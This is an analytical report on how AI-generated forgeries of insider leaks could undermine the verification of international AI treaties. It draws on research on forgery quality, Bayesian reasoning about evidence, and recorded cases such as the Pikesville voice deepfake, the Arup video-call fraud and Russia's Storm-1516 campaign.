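# AI-fabricated insider evidence and the verification of AI treaties

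## Insider reports in AI treaty verification and what it takes to believe one

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit how they, or the companies under their jurisdiction, develop or use artificial intelligence. A verifier, which may be an international body or another party to the treaty, checks whether states comply. Some of its information may come from people inside an AI developer or a government project, who pass on chat logs, invoices, photographs, recordings, or the configuration files that set up a training run. Insider evidence here means any material that purports to come from such a person, whether or not it does. Forgers have always been able to imitate it with enough effort, and language, image and voice models now let someone with no access to the organisation produce it too. A planted report, meaning an allegation whose sender knows the evidence is false, could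 turn a verifier against a state that has done nothing wrong.

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is legally binding, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June; the European Union had ratified the convention a month earlier, according to a separate Council of Europe (2026) notice. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US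 Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents disagree on broader regulation, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). There are therefore only proposals for what a treaty on frontier development would contain.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a draft AI treaty led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total measures the computation used to train a model.) The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released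 in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that endangers the verification system or advances frontier AI, since better algorithms would let developers do more with the permitted amount of computation. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

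### What employees can see

Chips are expensive, specialised and draw power, so a verifier can hope to count and meter them, but only once somebody has found them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names secret data centres as the hardest problem for a treaty that restricts research. Some of this research needs little hardware. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, but the people running the experiments know about them.

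*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme with six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

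Who could report a violation depends on the type of violation. If a developer falsely declares how it trained a model, the engineers on that project may notice. A hidden data centre has many more witnesses, including construction crews, maintenance staff, chip suppliers, and the finance, procurement and legal departments. Cheating on the technical layers of verification adds more witnesses, because someone has to tamper with the sensors or design a workload that fools them.

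Baker and colleagues design the scheme's whistleblower programme on the assumption that a state might block or alter an employee's messages as well as punish the sender. Ordinary encryption is little help to someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose screen a camera can see. They therefore propose that the developer regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, with every visit equally long so that outsiders cannot tell who talked. There, employees can privately read the employer's declarations about their own work. An employee who is unaware of any violation may still notice that the declared training code is not the code the team ran.

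Interviews draw on the same people as whistleblowing, but an interviewee may reveal something unintentionally, by telling a false story that contradicts a colleague's. Intelligence agencies have the great advantage of needing no cooperation from the state they watch. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. However, third parties find it hard to check what an agency says it knows. This is a serious drawback for a verifier who fears forgery, since the agency that supplies the evidence may serve the accused party's chief rival.

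How many potential witnesses are there? Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published contributor lists of three prominent model families.

| Model or family | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, without Microsoft staff) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres. Still, the hundreds of names matter, because a report becomes more likely as more people know of a violation. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the rest. Among 287 people the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. Among 20 people it is 18%. The 1% is invented, and real colleagues influence one another, so these figures only illustrate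 the effect. Baker and colleagues note that a violator could confine the secret to a small group of loyal, well-vetted and closely watched people. Automation also helps the violator, because fewer people need to be involved. The three lists describe models from 2023 and 2024, and Scher expects that by the time any agreement takes effect AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it.

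Verification researchers nonetheless rate whistleblowing highly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" and highly feasible in less than a year, whereas the vast majority of approaches they survey first need years of research. Scher's later catalogue of 28 mechanisms puts whistleblowers at the top of its list for finding covert projects and concludes that they and intelligence gathering would probably work best. One model it offers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues are less positive, describing whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to implement but their effectiveness as "unclear".

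These ratings are informed guesses, and nobody has tried such a programme under an AI treaty. They also come from a small group of people. Scher is an author of both favourable assessments and of the draft treaty, and Baker and colleagues thank Scher and Thiergart for feedback. The securities precedent is evidence that people will report their employers for money, but those employers could not normally have them arrested for espionage.

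The head counts above indicate how likely a true violation is to leak, but not whether a given report is true, since a planted report requires no insiders. Baker and colleagues consider one version of this problem, in which rewards tempt employees to invent allegations, and they suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim. That addresses people who want the money, but not a foreign intelligence service that wants the accusation made.

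### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can act on a false report, or it can dismiss a true one.

Acting on a false report benefits the accused party's rivals, because an inspection slows work at a competitor's data centre and puts confidential material within reach of foreigners. It also gives a pretext to any government that was already looking for a way out of the treaty, and it may satisfy an employee with a grudge. If the verifier dismisses a true report, the violator benefits because it can continue and may now know that someone has talked.

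A fruitless inspection embarrasses the verifier within weeks, while a missed violation can stay hidden for years. A verifier that cares about its reputation may therefore lean towards dismissing insider reports, even when missing a violation would do far more damage.

How sure a verifier should be before it acts depends on the size of the two harms. Let p be the probability that the report is true, F the harm from acting on a false report, and M the harm from dismissing a true one. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and dismissing costs p × M, so acting is the better choice whenever

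p / (1 − p) > F / M.

The left side is the odds that the report is true. If a missed violation is ten times as harmful as a needless inspection, odds of just over 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%, justify the inspection. The odds required depend on the response to the leak. Sanctions against an innocent state do much more harm than a needless inspection, so they require much higher odds.

### Hashes and signatures

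Two tools from cryptography come up in almost every proposal for authenticating records. The first is the hash, a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba. The string for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file without showing it to each other.

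Baker and colleagues use hashes in the secured office to prevent an employer from showing its staff an honest set of declarations and filing a dishonest set with the verifier. The verifier hashes what the employee sees and compares the result with the hash of what the employer filed. Someone who gives outsiders the hash of a record can also prove later that the record existed in exactly that form on that day. A structure called a Merkle tree lets one hash stand for millions of records.

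A digital signature ties a file to a key. The holder of a secret key computes the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The widely used RSA method can be shown with very small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the secret key is 7, and the file's hash, shrunk for the example, is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If somebody edits the file so that its hash becomes 5, the two no longer match. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret key, because 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no known method can factor in practice.

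Neither tool shows whether the content is true. A developer can sign a false declaration, and a thief can sign with a stolen key. A missing signature is also weak evidence against a leak, because an employee who photographs a screen or copies a chat log usually has no access to the organisation's signing key.

### Weighing a leak

Most leaks will therefore reach the verifier without cryptographic proof, and the verifier has to weigh imperfect clues. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

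posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the material is genuine before and after a check. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the check's result is if the material is genuine than if it is forged.

Suppose a verifier receives what looks like a training configuration and knows from experience that one such file in five is genuine. The prior odds are 1 to 4. The verifier checks whether the technical settings are consistent with one another, a test that 80% of genuine files and 10% of forgeries pass. If the file passes, the likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the probability that the file is genuine rises from 20% to 67%. If it fails, the ratio is 20/90, and the probability falls to about 5%.

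Better forging tools can lower the probability that a file is genuine in two ways. If they make forgeries ten times as numerous, the prior odds fall to 1 to 40, and a file that passes the same test has only a 17% probability of being genuine. If the number of forgeries stays the same but half of them pass the test, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.6 and the probability is 29%. If both happen, the probability is under 4%. More filtering of senders might offset the increase in forgeries, but catching better forgeries requires a different test.

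Even a genuine file does not prove that anyone broke the treaty. It may contain the configuration for a run that the verifier approved, or for a plan that the developer dropped. The verifier therefore needs to estimate the probability that a document is genuine separately from the probability that it proves a violation.

The easiest mistake with Bayes' rule is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the leaker sends three files and all of them pass. Multiplying by 8 three times would give odds of 128 to 1, or near certainty. That would be right only if a forger's second and third files were as unlikely to pass as the first, but a forger skilled enough to get one file past the test will probably get the others past it too. The ratio for the second file should therefore compare how likely it is to pass, given that the first file passed, if the leaker is genuine and if the leaker is a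 forger. If those probabilities are about the same, the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 2 to 1. The same applies to each further file.

Evidence from a source the leaker does not control is worth much more. An electricity record from the grid operator might fit the alleged training run, and such a fit might be eight times as likely if the files are genuine as if they are fabricated. In that case, the odds that the files are genuine would rise from 2:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. Interviewing several employees separately can help in the same way, provided that nobody has coached them all.

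## How generative models change the cost, number and quality of forged insider files

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company accused it of cheating its customers and drivers. According to the post, the company slowed down standard orders so that priority orders would look faster, and it gave each driver a secret "desperation score". Drivers who instantly accepted badly paid orders scored high, and the app then stopped offering them better ones. The post got more than 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*.

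Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes what happened when Casey Newton, a technology journalist, contacted the user. The user replied within nine minutes and, when Newton asked for proof of identity, sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred. The next morning Newton received an 18-page paper, supposedly from Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division", with "Confidential" on every page. It used charts, diagrams and formulas to describe the system behind the desperation score.

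The paper fooled Newton at first. It resembled many AI papers Newton had read, and Newton lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. The story was also plausible, because delivery platforms had taken drivers' tips before and Uber had run a secret tool called Greyball to evade regulators. Newton was also about to return from holiday and eager for a scoop, and admits to some wishful thinking.

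Newton then found several reasons to doubt the leak. The paper supported every allegation in the Reddit post, even those unrelated to a scoring system, and ended with proposals to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. The source made frequent spelling mistakes in conversation but not in the post. He said other reporters also had the paper and asked when Newton would publish, but he could not point to any colleague who might help explain it. Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which detected a hidden watermark from Google's own image generator. When Newton asked for his name and LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye, and he later deleted his account. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company then read the paper and told Newton that companies report experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not put sinister plans in writing.

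The watermark was the only technical trace. The other clues came from knowing how companies and leakers behave, and from asking questions. But the hoaxer was careless, so his failure is weak evidence of how a well-prepared forger would do.

### Why effort used to count

Newton writes in Platformer that until recently he would have trusted such a paper, mainly because of the work it must have taken. Few people would have spent weeks writing a technical paper to prank a reporter. A model can now write the paper in minutes and generate the badge in seconds.

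Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, a concept from Michael Spence. As *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) summarises the theory, a signal becomes more credible as it takes more of the sender's time, effort or reputation. It is informative because honest senders can produce it more easily than dishonest ones. An employee could always copy an existing 18-page paper in a minute, while an outsider had to invent one, but generative models have removed most of that difference.

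In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio falls. Suppose that half of genuine leakers can supply a long technical document, and that one hoaxer in a hundred used to make one. Receiving such a document then multiplied the odds that the source was genuine by 50. If half of hoaxers now attach one, the ratio is 1 and the document no longer affects the odds. These shares are invented, but there is real data on the same effect from the job market.

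Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price, typically between $30 and $250. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After programmers took up language models, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it stopped predicting who would finish. In a simulated market where written proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

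An honest employee who writes a careful explanation of a treaty violation can therefore also expect readers to trust it less than they would have in 2020.

Treaty inspectors have relied on similar signals. In February 2010, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described disputed intelligence documents about Iran's nuclear programme as "broadly consistent and credible in terms of the technical detail", the dates, and the people and organisations involved. Gareth Porter, a journalist who argues that the documents were forged, quotes the passage. According to the news agency IPS, the IAEA had also pointed out in earlier reports that the material seemed to come from several sources over different periods. Technical detail and consistency have since become easy to fake, though it is still hard to fake several independent sources.

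Code reviewers have already had to adapt. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), more than 80% gave great weight to test results and to how a contributor responded to initial feedback, compared with 23% for an active public profile. When they suspected that a contributor didn't understand the submitted code, they most often asked the contributor to demonstrate understanding before they would review it. A verifier could question a leaker in the same way, but a frightened employee may have good reasons to refuse to answer. The Uber source declined to name colleagues, and a real employee might have done the same.

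### What a model supplies and what it lacks

A language model can imitate the tone of an internal memo and the jargon of an engineering team, write hundreds of chat messages that agree with one another, and make an invoice match a training configuration. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what image models could do as of October 2026. These models render legible text, so they can produce notices, invoices, badges and screenshots. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five people recognisable across pictures, so a set of invented photographs can appear to confirm one another. Wu and colleagues rightly call such agreement weak corroboration, since all the pictures have the same origin. Some models also search the web for real landmarks and logos, and users can correct visible flaws by asking for changes. Someone who runs an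 open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, pays no fee per image and faces no moderation by a provider.

A model has no access to facts known only inside the organisation unless someone provides them. These include project code names, the name of an internal computing cluster, how a team numbers its experiments, and what two colleagues argued about last week. The model will generate plausible substitutes, which an insider can recognise as wrong. That is how the former ride-hailing engineer could dismiss a paper that had impressed Newton. Staff names are a weaker test, because developers publish lists of hundreds of contributors to their models. A verifier is also an outsider, so it can test a file against private facts only with access to the developer's current or former employees.

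### How good the forgeries are

The most reassuring evidence concerns identity documents. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) asked a range of image models to create such documents, place existing templates in realistic scenes, and replace portraits and text. The models got the general layout and colours right but failed on fine details. Tiny lettering was unreadable, security patterns became smooth surfaces, and portraits meant to look engraved looked like digital photographs. Vinogradov concludes that the models pose a limited threat where examiners inspect materials and textures, but warns that blurring or heavy compression can hide the flaws that reveal a forgery.

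The study was qualitative and used the models without further training. Some were several years old. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (May 2026) found that OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 produced more coherent images with cleaner textures and fewer of the small errors on which many detectors rely. More importantly, most insider evidence lacks security features such as a passport's holograms and special inks. Chat logs, invoices and configuration files are plain text that looks the same on every screen. Newton received only a photograph of the badge and never held the card itself.

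The quality of a forgery also depends on the document's language. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) reports 200 attempts to have models replace text on identity cards. The models rendered the characters correctly in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Under a treaty between the United States and China, a forged photograph of a Chinese document would therefore be easier to catch than one of an English document, at least if it were made with the models tested. Forged typed text would not be easier to catch in Chinese, because computers display it correctly in either language.

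The evidence is thinner for ordinary business documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) presents a collection of artificial documents for testing data-extraction software. It reports that six volunteers without special expertise saw pairs of pages, one real and one from the collection, and picked the real page in 38% of cases. The volunteers could also abstain, so a score below the 50% expected from guessing does not mean that the artificial pages looked more real than the real ones. The visible weaknesses were overly regular handwriting and missing company logos, which the developers had left out on purpose.

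None of these studies shows how often people use such forgeries. Wu and colleagues relied largely on developers' descriptions of their own products and on published incidents, which they say cannot measure how common misuse is. Their examples include a forged company-dissolution statement and a false announcement of an executive's appointment, both examined by Chinese journalists in April 2026. In November, an AI-generated image of a purported internal memo about iPhones from an American law enforcement agency also went viral, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27* (2026).

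Sources disagree about how much the forgery website OnlyFake relied on AI. The site sold pictures of identity documents for about $15 each. Das and colleagues call the pictures AI-generated and report that the operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in ready-made templates with ordinary editing software and used AI only for details such as portraits. If so, forgery at that price did not depend on generative models.

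### Real files with false ones among them

A forger who has genuine files has much less to invent. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from 47 real bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents replaced the owner's identity with those of three fictitious loan applicants and left the layout, dates and amounts unchanged. Three experienced reviewers, who did not know the files had been altered, made 132 judgements. They identified a real sign of forgery in only 14, always from mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. They sometimes complained about a page's appearance, but in each case the original looked the same.

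| Inconsistency in the file | Judgements | Found a real sign of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues knew about the mismatches and left them in, so a more consistent set of forgeries would presumably have been harder to detect. The study had three reviewers and no unaltered files for comparison, so it cannot establish a general detection rate. Some of the researchers also have ties to a company that works on fraud. Still, the results suggest that a verifier should spend its time comparing numbers across documents, because looking for visual flaws did not help the reviewers.

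Political operatives mixed real and false files before they had language models. On 5 May 2017, two days before the French presidential runoff, someone released 15 gigabytes of data stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) counts 21,075 emails. The release combined faked memos with genuine but unimportant correspondence, according to the Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack*. The genuine emails made the fakes more credible, since nobody could dismiss the whole collection as invented, but the fakes also cast doubt on the genuine emails. CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* argues that a few poorly forged documents, together with a public that had learned from the 2016 American election, discredited the entire operation.

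Macron won with 66% of the vote, but this does not prove that mixing forged files with real ones fails, because the leak had other weaknesses. The disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo told the German broadcaster DW that the campaign apparently had no significant dirt to expose and that the collection was too large for Macron's opponents to analyse in time. In 2026 a language model can read 21,075 emails within hours, and better forgeries would be less likely to discredit the files around them.

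Spot checks are a poor defence against a few forgeries mixed into genuine files. Suppose a leaker sends 1,000 emails, of which five are forged, and the verifier thoroughly examines 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains a forgery is about 10%. Finding 20 genuine emails does show that the sender had access to the organisation's files, but a hacker could have that access too. The verifier needs to authenticate the email that contains the allegation.

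It is easy to check whether a file belongs to a genuine collection if the collection is public. Digital Journal reported on a false story about Macron that cited an email supposedly from the released files of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and anyone could confirm that the files contained no such email. An AI developer's internal files are not public, so a verifier would have to ask the developer it suspects whether a file is genuine.

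### What a flood of reports does to the office that reads them

Suppose a treaty has an office that receives insider reports. Each month g genuine and m forged reports arrive, and the staff spend h hours checking each one. Their checks pass a share s of the genuine reports and a share p of the forged ones. The workload in hours is

h(g + m),

and the precision, meaning the share of passed reports that are genuine, is

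gs / (gs + mp).

All the inputs that follow are assumptions. Suppose the office receives 5 genuine and 5 forged reports a month (g = m = 5) and spends 8 hours checking each one (h = 8). As in the earlier example of a leaked configuration file, the checks pass 80% of genuine reports and 10% of forged ones. The office then needs 80 hours a month, about half of one employee's time. On average it passes 4 genuine reports and 0.5 forged ones, so its precision, the share of passed reports that are genuine, is 4/4.5, or 89%.

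If the number of forged reports rises a hundredfold, the office needs 8 × 505 = 4,040 hours a month, or about 25 full-time employees. It still passes 4 genuine reports, but it also passes 50 forged ones, so the precision drops to 7%.

| Assumption | Forged reports a month | Share of forgeries passed | Hours a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 10% | 80 | 89% |
| Better forgeries | 5 | 50% | 80 | 62% |
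| More forgeries | 500 | 10% | 4,040 | 7% |
| More and better forgeries | 500 | 50% | 4,040 | 1.6% |

With these inputs, an increase in the number of forgeries does more harm than an improvement in their quality. The checks could pass only one forgery in a thousand if they were to restore the original precision against 500 forgeries.

An office that cannot hire more staff can check only 10 of the 505 reports in its 80 hours a month. If it picks them at random, it will pass about one genuine report a year, where it used to pass four a month. A violator could therefore benefit from a flood of false reports even if the office believed none of them. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, similarly told Platformer that hoaxers can now "bog down reporters" with evidence just credible enough to need checking, and Russian influence operations already use the tactic.

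The hundredfold increase is the least certain assumption, because nobody has measured how many fabricated leaks reach newsrooms or regulators. AI would also help the office work faster, but it would have to cut the average check from 8 hours to under 10 minutes for the office to keep up. Many of the forgeries might be crude, and a sender who produced them in bulk might repeat a mistake, so the office could reject hundreds of reports after finding it once.

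### Whether documents were ever the hard part

A sceptic could object that planted reports have always succeeded or failed for reasons other than the quality of the documents. In 2004 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast allegations about George W. Bush's military service that turned out to rest on documents forged without generative AI. The people behind the Macron leak had a mass of genuine emails but published them on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for false information. ECFR's *The Macron leak that wasn't* recounts that even WikiLeaks, an outlet often associated with Russian hacks, warned that the leak could be a practical joke. The Uber hoaxer had a paper good enough to fool a specialist reporter for a while, but no identity or colleagues to back it up. Newton says no good reporter would have published a story based on one document and an unknown source.

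On this view, the best protection is to control who can report. The secured office that Baker and colleagues propose would do this by letting only employees sent by the developer speak to the verifier. An outsider with a perfect forgery could not get in, and the number of false reports could not rise a hundredfold however cheap forgery became. An employee with a grudge, or one working for a foreign government, could still tell the verifier a false story.

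This objection is strong where the verifier relies on such an office, but a treaty may also need an anonymous mailbox. Employees at a secret site have no other way to report, because the developer would never send them to the verifier, and a mailbox that protects them must accept messages from strangers. Intelligence agencies already have a channel, because governments can hand a dossier directly to the verifier, as they did with the documents about Iran. The agencies could also afford skilled forgers before 2022, so cheap models change less for them than for a lone activist or a prankster.

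An accusation can also become public before it reaches the verifier. Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*, reports that Tony Xu, the head of the delivery company DoorDash, publicly denied the Reddit allegations on 3 January, before Newton had exposed them as fake and even though the post had not named DoorDash. The company's head of corporate affairs later told Axios that it would have responded the same way if it had known the post was fake. A government accused of running a secret data centre could come under similar pressure, and its rivals could demand an inspection before the verifier had examined any files.

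## Recorded frauds and influence operations since 2022

Police, journalists and governments have documented a number of forgeries since 2022, including the food-delivery hoax. People made them for money, for political effect or out of personal spite. The one most like a planted insider report comes from an American high school.

### The Pikesville recording

On 17 January 2024 a recording began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish residents in private. Police traced it to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. According to The Baltimore Banner, Eiswert had started an investigation into a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorised to his roommate, a basketball coach. Eiswert and Darien had also talked about not renewing Darien's contract.

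Every copy of the clip traced back to an email sent to Darien himself and two colleagues from an account that police later tied to him. One colleague forwarded it to news media, a civil rights organisation and a student she expected to spread it fast. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that the clip was on social media about half an hour after the email. Within hours one version was approaching two million views, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. NDTV reported that the activist DeRay McKesson demanded Eiswert's dismissal in front of nearly a million followers and later conceded that the clip had fooled him.

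The speaker named members of staff and used school jargon such as "grade-level expectations". Darien worked at the school and knew these details, which an outsider with a language model would have had to guess. He also had a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023, which he uploaded to a commercial voice-cloning site. Alfie Malone, a local podcaster, compared the clip with genuine recordings of Eiswert before sharing it and found that they sounded the same. That comparison might have exposed a poor impressionist, but a good clone passes it about as often as a real voice does. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and Malone learned almost nothing about whether the voice was real or cloned. He told the BBC that the clip was convincing mainly because it fitted his own experience of racism.

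Eiswert told detectives on the first day that he had never said those things, and that he suspected AI and suspected Darien. When the Banner published the union's statement that the clip was fake, many readers took it for an excuse. This was understandable, since a guilty principal could have said the same.

Two months later, audio experts told the Banner that the evidence of AI was overwhelming, though they could not be completely sure. The voice was flat, the background was unusually clean, and the speaker hardly seemed to breathe. Several detection programs also classified the recording as AI-generated. The police consulted two academics, Catalin Grigoras and Hany Farid. Grigoras found traces of AI generation and background noise added afterwards for realism. Farid found that someone had spliced several recordings together.

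The forensic findings supported Eiswert's denial but could not identify the forger. Police identified Darien through the email account and the school's network records, and arrested him in April, more than three months after the clip appeared. They needed nine months to get into his phone. Detectives also found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to the cloning site, and stored a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3". In April 2025 Darien accepted a plea deal and a four-month jail sentence for disrupting school operations, without directly admitting guilt, Newsday reported.

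The school district had immediately removed Eiswert in response to the recording, and he received death threats and later moved to another school. Teachers feared that someone had hidden microphones in the building, and one took sensitive phone calls in a parked car. When the BBC visited months after the arrest, a neighbour talked about the clip for several minutes as though it were real, until her husband reminded her that it was fake.

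The case weakens two of the defences that looked promising against outsiders. Checking for private facts is a poor test when the forger knows them. A secured office that admits only employees would also have admitted Darien, who had a grudge and was allowed in the building. A treaty verifier would be in a weaker position than the Baltimore police because it could not search the phone of an anonymous informant in another country. It could at least ask the accused who might have made the recording, as the police did on the first day.

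### Impersonation for money

The best-known theft by deepfake took place in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. An employee received a message supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain about a secret transaction, and suspected fraud. A video call then removed the employee's doubts. The other participants looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, but all of them were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud about a week after the first message by asking head office.

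The employee was right to suspect the message and look for confirmation. But the fraudsters also controlled the confirmation, so the several familiar faces on the screen amounted to a single source. Calling head office on a known number would have been a more reliable check than seeing any number of faces.

Most fraud with forged evidence is much smaller. The software company AppZen told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found among expense claims that September, up from none a year earlier. The rest were made with older methods. The figure is rough, because AppZen sells software that detects such receipts and can count only the ones it detects.

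### Surrender and vote-buying

Political fakes have had less obvious success. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, he seemed to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The head sat awkwardly on the body and the voice did not sound like his. The Ukrainian government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky answered with a genuine one the same day. There is no sign that any soldier surrendered because of the fake.

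Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both immediately called it fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage just before a vote, which made a rebuttal harder to spread. Šimečka's party lost. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, and doing so would be hard because so many other things influence voters.

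A fake meant to influence a decision with a deadline only has to go undetected until the decision is made. A treaty verifier can usually take a few more days to check the evidence, unless the accusation is already public and governments are demanding an immediate answer.

### Storm-1516 and the invented whistleblower

Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation campaign, has produced the largest documented series of political fakes. The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) attributes it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. VIGINUM, the French service that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 of its operations between August 2023 and early March 2025, or about four a month. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) blamed Russia for all of them. The Moscow Times (2025) reported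 that Germany had formally accused Russia of using Storm-1516 to interfere in its 2025 election, an accusation the Russian embassy called "baseless, unfounded and absurd".

According to UNITED24 Media's summary of Microsoft's analysis, the influence operation Storm-1516 often spreads a story in three stages. A fake whistleblower or journalist releases a video on a channel built for the purpose, a network of covertly run websites repeats the story, and pro-Russian officials and influencers amplify it. The operation tried to discredit several German politicians, including Marcus Faber, a supporter of Ukraine who chaired the parliamentary defence committee. According to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, a deepfake video showed a former defence adviser from Faber's office apparently revealing that Faber was a Russian agent. A similar video of a former engineer making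 accusations against an AI developer would be the kind of planted report a treaty verifier has to fear.

An attack in the summer of 2026 used forgeries against Raphaël Glucksmann, a member of the European Parliament, firm supporter of Ukraine and likely candidate in the French presidential election of 2027. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) reports that a website imitating the French news outlet Blast claimed his partner, the journalist Léa Salamé, had tried to bribe the media for favourable coverage. In The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026), Glucksmann says the story came with false documents, AI imitations of voices and a fake video. One of the imitated voices was that of Edwy Plenel, a well-known investigative journalist.

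Plenel confirmed that the article and the voice were fake. *Après un deepfake visant Raphaël Glucksmann, le parquet ouvre une enquête* (Loupia, 2026) reports that French authorities detected the campaign in the last days of July, Glucksmann made it public on 3 August, and the Paris prosecutor opened an inquiry three days later. Very few internet users saw the fakes about Glucksmann and two other politicians directly, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026), although the news media covered them widely. More people probably learned of the fakes from reports exposing them than saw the fakes themselves.

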